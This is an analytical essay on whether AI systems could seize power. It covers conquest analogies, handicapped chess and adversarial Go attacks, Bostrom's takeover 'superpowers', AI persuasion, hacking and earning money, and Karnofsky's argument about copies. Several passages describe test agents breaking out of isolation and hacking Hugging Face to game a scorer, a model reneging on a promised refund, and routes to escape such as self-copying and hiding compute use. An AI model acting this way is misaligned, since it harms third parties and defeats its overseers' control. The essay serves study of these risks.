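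On those figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that won, and the siege was largely a war between two Mesoamerican alliances. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men brought down an empire. He gives most of the credit to disease and to divisions among native peoples, and ranks steel weapons below them. Technology alone had not been enough the year before, when the Spaniards had the same swords and horses but far fewer allies, and had to flee.

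Francisco Pizarro was even more heavily outnumbered. In 1532, at Cajamarca in Peru, he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men and no native army on his side, while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. He invited Atahualpa to a meeting, hid his men around the square and attacked the emperor's escort, which had not come prepared for battle. Horses and steel made the slaughter possible, but the plan depended on experience. The Spaniards had been seizing native rulers for decades, and Cortés had recently done it in Mexico. Pizarro could not read, so he hadn't learned the tactic from books. Atahualpa had never met Europeans and had little reason to expect an ambush from so few. Disease and a civil war had already weakened the empire, and native allies joined Pizarro afterwards, but an Inca state still held out in the mountains for another forty years.

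Disease does not explain the third case, because Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in India, fought people who had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511. At Malacca he had little more than a thousand men against 20,000 or more defenders, according to Portuguese accounts. The defenders had cannon too, but the Portuguese had ships that could carry heavy guns across an ocean, which let them choose where to fight. Albuquerque's strategy was to seize the ports that controlled trade and leave the interior alone. Of the three cases, this is probably the best evidence that technology and good planning bring power, but it is also the smallest conquest, since he gained harbours and tolls but no empire on land.

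People still write about all three men because they succeeded. Others with similar equipment failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. A fair estimate of how much a small technological lead helps would have to count the failures too. Kokotajlo's three cases can show only that such a takeover is possible. He has since accepted that such a takeover needs a society already in disarray, though he thinks such disarray is fairly common. Reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

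The conquests are also weak evidence about intelligence in the narrow sense. There is no evidence that Spaniards or Portuguese were better at reasoning than Aztecs, Incas or Malays. The Europeans had inherited different tools and knew more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them. A superintelligence would have to acquire similar advantages before the comparison applied, and it would lack Pizarro's element of surprise if people were already watching it for signs of danger.

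The Mexican case, however, makes Patel's account of power less reassuring. Cortés arrived with no authority over anyone in Mexico and was defying the governor who had sent him. Within about two years he won the cooperation of tens of thousands of people, mostly by being useful against an enemy they already had. They did not need to think him legitimate or share his goals. His allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least eighty to one at the siege, but according to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

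## How large a disadvantage can better play overcome in games?

Games are the one place where researchers can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources, because in a board game they can take a piece away from the stronger player and play again a thousand times. Nobody can rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan to see how much the Spaniards' tools and planning would have achieved without their allies.

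### Elo ratings

Vinding's chess figures come from a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which many other games also use. The winner of a game takes rating points from the loser, and takes more of them if the win was a surprise. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

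where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player 400 points ahead expects 0.91.

In 2023, the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545 and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, had 2839, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* in Understanding AI. The 706-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−706/400)), or about 0.98, against Carlsen. The gap is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

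A small advantage also grows over many rounds. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern considers a smaller gap of 476 points, which gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

These figures describe games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A new AI system would start at a disadvantage to the people who might oppose it, so games with a handicap are a better comparison.

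### Chess with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Since 2024, volunteers have trained versions of it to start without a knight, a rook or a queen, which chess players call giving *odds*. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers, and anyone can play them online.

| Human's advantage | Opponent | Time per player | Score (Leela–human) |
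|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec a move | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 sec | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 44.5–14.5 |
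| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 sec | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 sec | 14–20 |

Training Leela for the handicap made a great difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara beat an ordinary version of Leela, but nine months later a specialised version beat Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. The specialised version achieved its result against Lenderman at a slower speed, which gave him more time to avoid blunders (Leela Chess Zero, *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024).

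The closest thing to a controlled experiment is the hundreds of games that former US champion Joel Benjamin has played against the chess engine Leela at different odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that, with ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move, he scored 94% with an extra queen but only 28% with an extra rook. His score with the extra rook rose to 43% when he also had the first move. With an extra knight, he won one game, drew 14 and lost 62. So for Benjamin at this speed, the extra material needed to offset Leela's greater skill is somewhere between a rook and a queen.

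That point moves when people have longer to think. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in which the humans had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2321, the level of a strong master. With the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 in blitz games against top grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2714. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to break even with an extra knight.

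Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Nakamura drew a match against Leela with an extra queen at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished ahead.

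In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Chris Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objects that fast games prove little because players blunder too easily. Kaufman accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, and that people with an extra queen usually lose only after a fairly obvious mistake. The objection is weaker for rook odds. In Jerusalem, players with plenty of time and prize money at stake still lost, mostly in complicated positions where they overlooked something. Nobody there won with a Stockfish accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%.

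### Why enough material still wins

A chess position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. When the human has an extra rook or queen, that result is a human win, so Leela can win only if the human makes mistakes.

An ordinary program handles such positions badly because it assumes the best possible reply. When it is a knight down, every move loses against perfect play, so it picks the one that delays defeat the longest. Kaufman (2025) explains that searching further ahead therefore made Leela worse. He limited it to about 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, roughly as far as a grandmaster might see, and to 800 at queen odds. He raised the knight limit to 30,000 after Leela did badly on the first day against Benjamin, who had an hour for each game. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that when playing from behind, keeping up the tension, sometimes by giving away even more pawns,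 matters much more than finding the best moves.

The side with extra material wants to exchange pieces. Every equal exchange increases its advantage, because five pieces against four is a better ratio than nine against eight. An exchange also leaves fewer pieces to blunder with. The humans who won in Jerusalem simplified into endgames that were easy enough to win. At the extreme, a beginner who has learned the method can win with a king and queen against a lone king every time, even if the opponent is the best program in the world.

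People can also keep the game simple. One amateur on Kaufman's forum, playing with an extra rook, blocked the board with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. He drew five of his fourteen games this way and lost the other nine. Leela's settings helped him, because they make Leela accept draws by repetition when it is far behind.

Some games leave no room for skill. Any careful player can draw at noughts and crosses, and no choice of number improves the odds at roulette. Greater intelligence helps only where an opponent makes mistakes that a better player can exploit. There are far more chances for mistakes in politics, war and business than in noughts and crosses, but there may be very few when the obstacle is a locked door or a missing signature.

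### Go and its blind spots

In Go, a weaker player gets a head start by placing extra stones on the board. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and beat him. Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2016, played two games with the same head start against the Korean program HanDol in 2019, winning one and losing one. Two stones gave the best humans a real chance of winning but did not guarantee it. With nine stones, a human professional would have a virtually 100% chance of winning against any opponent, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

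But Wang and colleagues found that an opponent can beat such programs without being good at Go. They trained an *adversary*, a program built only to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond in any position. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97% of games against a version much stronger than any human.

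The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary by playing normal Go. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle should not occur if one number describes how strong a player is, as Elo ratings assume.

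People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top KataGo program without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the trap to its training. The original adversary soon stopped working, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

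Tseng and colleagues then tried two defences of their own. They first put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining, after which it lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had seen. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, still beat it 81% of the time at a moderate depth of search. The retraining gave partial protection, since attacks became harder when the program searched further. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but the ring attack beat that too.

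A superintelligence might have similar blind spots, and people with far less ability might be able to exploit them. But the attackers could play as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. They would have had a harder time against a system that learned from each attempt, or one that they could play only once. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty against a government, because it would have no copy of the government to practise on. Kaufman's team, by contrast, could tune Leela against programs that imitate grandmasters.

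### Hidden information and negotiation

Programs also do well in games with hidden information, unlike chess and Go. In 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. That is only about $15 a hand, in a game where each player started every hand with $20,000. Luck decided most hands, so Libratus needed to play many of them to turn its small advantage into a reliable one. Its opponents also got their lost chips back before the next hand, whereas the losing side in a war does not recover its losses this way.

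StarCraft is a video game in which two players build armies on a map they can only partly see. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, though top professionals could still beat it.

Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice their average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, and that people were still better at deception and persuasion. Cicero is also several years old, so its weakness at persuasion is weak evidence about later systems.

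### Is the world like a game?

Lee thinks superhuman chess programs have misled people about AI. Chess has simple, fixed rules and no hidden information, so a program can get better just by calculating more. Most important tasks depend instead on knowledge that somebody has to gather by trial and error. Military planners, for example, rarely know all the facts, and their plans go wrong once fighting starts.

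A reader's comment under the Understanding AI essay replies that the world has fixed rules too, namely the laws of physics. It does, but that doesn't help much, because nobody can observe the whole world or calculate most of the consequences. The comment's better point is that even chess is far too large to search completely, so programs rely on rough judgements about which positions are promising, and similar methods work in StarCraft. Poker and StarCraft show that hidden information alone doesn't protect weaker players. But the programs that mastered them could practise millions of times in a perfect simulation, so Lee's objection still holds where no such simulation exists.

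The rules of chess also protect the weaker player. Leela cannot bribe its opponent, buy back its missing knight or recruit enemy pieces, whereas Cortés persuaded the Tlaxcalans to change sides. Gwern points out that an agent in the world can often change a problem instead of solving it as set. For example, warehouse robots are worse than people at finding their way around, so companies put barcodes on the floor. Open rules therefore give the better player more options, but they also give more to its opponents, who can form alliances, change the law or switch off the power. The better player probably gains more when both sides can act freely, because finding unusual options is a skill. That advantage could still be small for a system whose opponents control the building it runs in.

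The handicap results support the claim that greater skill can outweigh a real disadvantage in resources, even against the world's best players. They also suggest that opponents do better when they have time to think and can keep the situation simple. But the handicaps were small compared with the one a new AI system would face. A full set of pieces is worth 39 points by the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Leela has 92% of its opponent's material when it starts without a knight, and 77% when it starts without its queen. An AI system with no money, property or legal authority is closer to a lone king, which cannot win however well it plays, because the rules give it no way to get more pieces.

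## How could an AI system gain influence, access and money?

Unlike a lone king in chess, an AI system that starts with no money or authority may be able to gain both, by talking to people, breaking into computers or doing paid work. Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help such a system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group on his book, gives the list and the use he saw for each:

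- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself more intelligent
- *Strategizing*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- *Social manipulation*: winning support, and getting people to release it from their control
- *Hacking*: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control
- *Technology research*: creating weapons, surveillance systems and space transport
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to spend on a takeover

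Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and no present AI system has one. But a system would not need all six superpowers at the start, because it could use one to develop others. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could improve its social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, the system improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only at the end.

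Social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity work through people, computers and markets that already exist, so researchers can test current AI systems for these abilities. Technology research, by contrast, would create new means of power.

### Persuasion

An AI system can try to persuade people to do things it cannot do itself, such as signing a contract or unlocking a door. In 2022, the Diplomacy program Cicero was still less persuasive than its human opponents. By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than experts, at least in writing.

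*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further opinions moved than in the control group.

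| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues as a group, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public did better than the AI average.

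The fourth experiment used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with one of them or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

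The AI systems seem to have won by writing more than the debaters. Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

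This suggests a limit to persuading people by making more claims, though not to persuasion in general. Making roughly three times as many claims gained the AI about four more points. Another tripling would be hard to fit in, because an ordinary reader already needs about eight minutes of a 14-minute conversation to read six or seven replies of 294 words. At human speed, the AI argued about as well as the best-prepared people. A more intelligent system might instead learn a great deal about one person, or talk to them for months in a convincing voice. The experiments tested neither method, so they can't show where either would stop working.

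Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that produced by people from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. A system that relied on public support would therefore have to keep talking to people. That may not be hard, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

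All the participants were paid volunteers with very little at stake. By contrast, a bank manager asked to release funds, or an engineer asked to switch off a safeguard, has rules to follow, colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious. But an AI system could approach thousands of such people at once, and might need only one of them to agree. Average shifts of opinion on UK policy don't show how often that kind of persuasion would succeed.

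### Hacking

An AI system that breaks into a computer doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the computer will run commands from any user with the right credentials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures how well they can break into simulated company networks. One of these, *The Last Ones*, requires 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

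In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to finish the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, *Cooling Tower*, which it did in three of ten attempts. The same paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts.

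The simulated networks are much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network, there are no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

It is clearer how fast AI systems are improving at hacking than how good they are now. AISI also tests them on shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest ones that a system completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. How much better is unknown, because Mythos Preview solved all six of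 the longest tasks every time.

No developer's lead lasts long. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Many other people, including network defenders, would therefore soon have hacking tools about as good as a new AI system's own, unless that system was improving much faster than these models have.

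### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, AI agents broke into a real company that had defences, without being asked to. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

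*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find out how the test was scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

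According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took complete control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of machines. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

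The agents had organised themselves without human help. One took over another's notes because it had a larger budget, then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that a single agent could not have, even with a very long time to work. But the agents also got in each other's way. One complained on the message board that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause them.

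They gained nothing from all this effort. Many of the tasks they were stuck on were impossible as set. They had worked out the hidden codes within hours of setting up their message board, but thought they still needed to break into computers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the codes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the codes days earlier and passed.

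The conditions also favoured the models. OpenAI had left out the safeguards that its public products use, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents on its own hardware and let many of them run for days. A system that had to pay for its computing power, or hide how much it was using, could not easily have attacked on this scale. Even so, the break-in at Hugging Face shows that models can get into a working company with staff and security software, which AISI's simulations leave open.

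### Money

Hacking is illegal and persuasion may fail, but an AI system can earn money openly and use it to buy computing power and hire people. So far, AI systems have been mediocre at running businesses.

AI systems can out-argue debate champions and still be easy to talk into bad deals. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. In about a month it lost roughly a fifth of its $1,000, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts and ordering metal cubes that it then sold below cost. By the end of the year, newer Claude models following stricter procedures were running shops in three cities and mostly making a profit. But when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a similar setup, they persuaded the AI to give away its stock,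 including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record by finishing with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which might have cost a real business more than it saved.

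An AI system can trade without inventory or customers, but it has to compete with professionals. In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, two had made a profit and the other four had lost roughly a third or more of their money. The period was too short and the market too volatile to judge the models' skill. Stronger models have since replaced all those in these tests, so the results probably understate what AI can now earn.

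AI companies already take in billions of dollars from work that their systems do, but the systems own none of it. No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so a bank account, a company or a building has to belong to somebody else. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because any person or program with the secret key can spend the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, which had been asking for funds on Twitter. Speculators then bought up a cryptocurrency that it was promoting, and the chatbot's holdings rose to more than a million dollars, though its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

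A very profitable system would first make its owner rich. It could gain power of its own only if the owner let it decide how to spend the money, or if it could deceive the owner about where the money went. Owners are quite likely to let it decide some of the spending, since an owner who checks every purchase loses much of the benefit of automation.

### Can it keep what it gains?

Hugging Face's security system, which uses AI to sort through alerts, detected the attack, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face reports that it also closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. It also used AI to analyse the attack, which took hours instead of days. The first commercial models it tried rejected its requests because they could not distinguish an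 investigator from an attacker.

But the attack was largely over by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. The remaining agents made little effort to keep their access. One told the others that its credentials no longer worked. Another assumed that a server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A system that had planned to keep its access would have prepared for discovery, so this attack is weak evidence about how well defenders would do against such a system.

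OpenAI had more warning but responded more slowly. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers these missed signals. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed their access and wiped their message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet. While Hugging Face was cleaning up, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

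OpenAI detected this on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI found out only then that it was responsible for the break-in. Defenders who notice an intruder can therefore remove it, but they may notice late, misjudge what they have seen, or block one means of access while another still works.

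The agents also had a weakness that their hacking skill had not removed. They ran on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could switch off. An AI system that had copied itself onto machines elsewhere would be much harder to stop, because people would have to find every copy. People also cannot take back information that an intruder has already read.

Opinions changed by persuasion drift back within months, but decisions made in the meantime can last longer. A signed contract or a new law stays in force after the people who agreed to it have changed their minds, and reversing it takes effort. Persuasion is therefore most useful to an AI system that can use a brief advantage to secure a lasting decision. This would be harder if people discovered that the system had misled them, since they would presumably reconsider what they had agreed to.

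Courts and banks can freeze money, and governments can change the rules of a market. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion thinks the world would sooner close its stock markets for good, and make buyers sign for shares in person on paper, than let a single AI trader dominate them. Another thinks a system working inside an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or a national military, might be impossible to stop before it was too late.

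The second commenter has a point about motives, though "impossible" is too strong. Nobody at Hugging Face wanted the intruders to stay, but a profitable AI-run company would have shareholders, staff and customers who wanted it to continue. Many of them would defend it against anyone trying to shut it down. An AI system might therefore find it easier to hold on to money it earned for other people than to anything it stole.

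## Could AI systems prevail by number, speed and economic output?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people if enough of them worked together. He sets aside Bostrom's superpowers and assumes that each system can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer.

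### Karnofsky's calculation

Developers use far more computing power to create, or *train*, an AI system than to run it. Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore already has the computers to run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that a copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second. The computers that trained the system could then run copies for a total of

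10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Estimates for systems released in 2025 give a much smaller number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Figures for the computing power needed to run a copy are harder to find. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It also estimates that a person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. At 300 billion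 FLOP per token, a copy that thinks at human speed needs about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training (FLOP) | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Running one copy (FLOP per second) | 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| Total running time | 300 million years | 6 million years |

Six million is probably still too high, because GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, while a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in that time. At GPT-5's rate, the computers could run between 200,000 and 2 million copies for a year. The calculation also combines two companies' systems, because neither company publishes both figures.

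However, a developer can use more computers than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that all the chips OpenAI used to run models could do the work of about 7 million people, though the number could be anywhere from 400,000 to 300 million. By the end of that year, OpenAI had nearly twice as much computing power for running models, judging by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

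But Epoch AI counts only tasks that AI can already do, whereas Karnofsky assumes a system that can do nearly all of a person's intellectual work. His assumption matters more than any of the numbers, because running more copies will not complete a task that every copy fails in the same way. OpenAI has reported that its agents still needed human help on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

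Even 300 million human-level workers would not obviously be enough. The United States has slightly more people than that, and it could not defeat the rest of the world combined. The AI copies Karnofsky describes would also run on computers that people could switch off. He replies that they could recruit or threaten people into renting servers for them, or pretend to do their normal work while using a company's machines for something else. This part of the argument, which he calls speculative, depends on many copies keeping a secret. His conclusion is more plausible if the number of copies grows quickly after the first year.

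### Ten more years of growth

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of this growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Developers could then run 10 billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

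The investment trend is very unlikely to last ten years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. If that spending grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would reach about $9,500 trillion a year, some eighty times what the world now produces annually.

Genewein and colleagues also consider the case where investment doesn't grow. Better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. A task that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost just under $1,000. They add that better systems may need much more computing power per copy, and that developers may use much of the gain for research instead of running more copies.

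Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large ones over a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, because they assume that each copy becomes ten times cheaper to run. After ten years, their figure is nearly ten thousand times larger than Genewein and colleagues' figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports a lower figure than Genewein and colleagues'. It reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while their first two trends imply 3.75-fold growth. Using 2.5 instead would give a 560-millionfold increase over the decade, about a twentieth of theirs.

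These very large numbers measure how many copies of a given system developers could run. Whether any of those copies could replace a person depends on how much AI's abilities improve, which nobody can determine from the amount of computing power alone.

### What copies can do that employees can't

A company that needs ten thousand more engineers has to find people who have each spent years in training. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer could train one AI specialist, run ten thousand copies of it, and pause them when there was no more work. The copies could also pool what they learned. If one discovered how to repair a certain machine, an update could give all the others the same skill. This sharing has a limit, because a record of another copy's actions doesn't always show which action caused which result.

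Copies can also work faster than people. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), users of large models typically expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the human thinking rate. A copy running at that speed day and night would produce roughly as many tokens each day as a person does in twelve working days, though some of those tokens would be worth less than a person's thoughts. Chips produce the most tokens in total when they serve hundreds of users at once, but each user then gets slower answers, so past a certain point an owner has to choose between more copies and faster ones.

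AI companies don't publish how many agents they run at once, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July 2026 hacking tests. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI laboratories employed around ten thousand people in total. The number of agents in ordinary use is probably rising fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

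On some tasks, many ordinary minds cannot match one very good one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but Kasparov won, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

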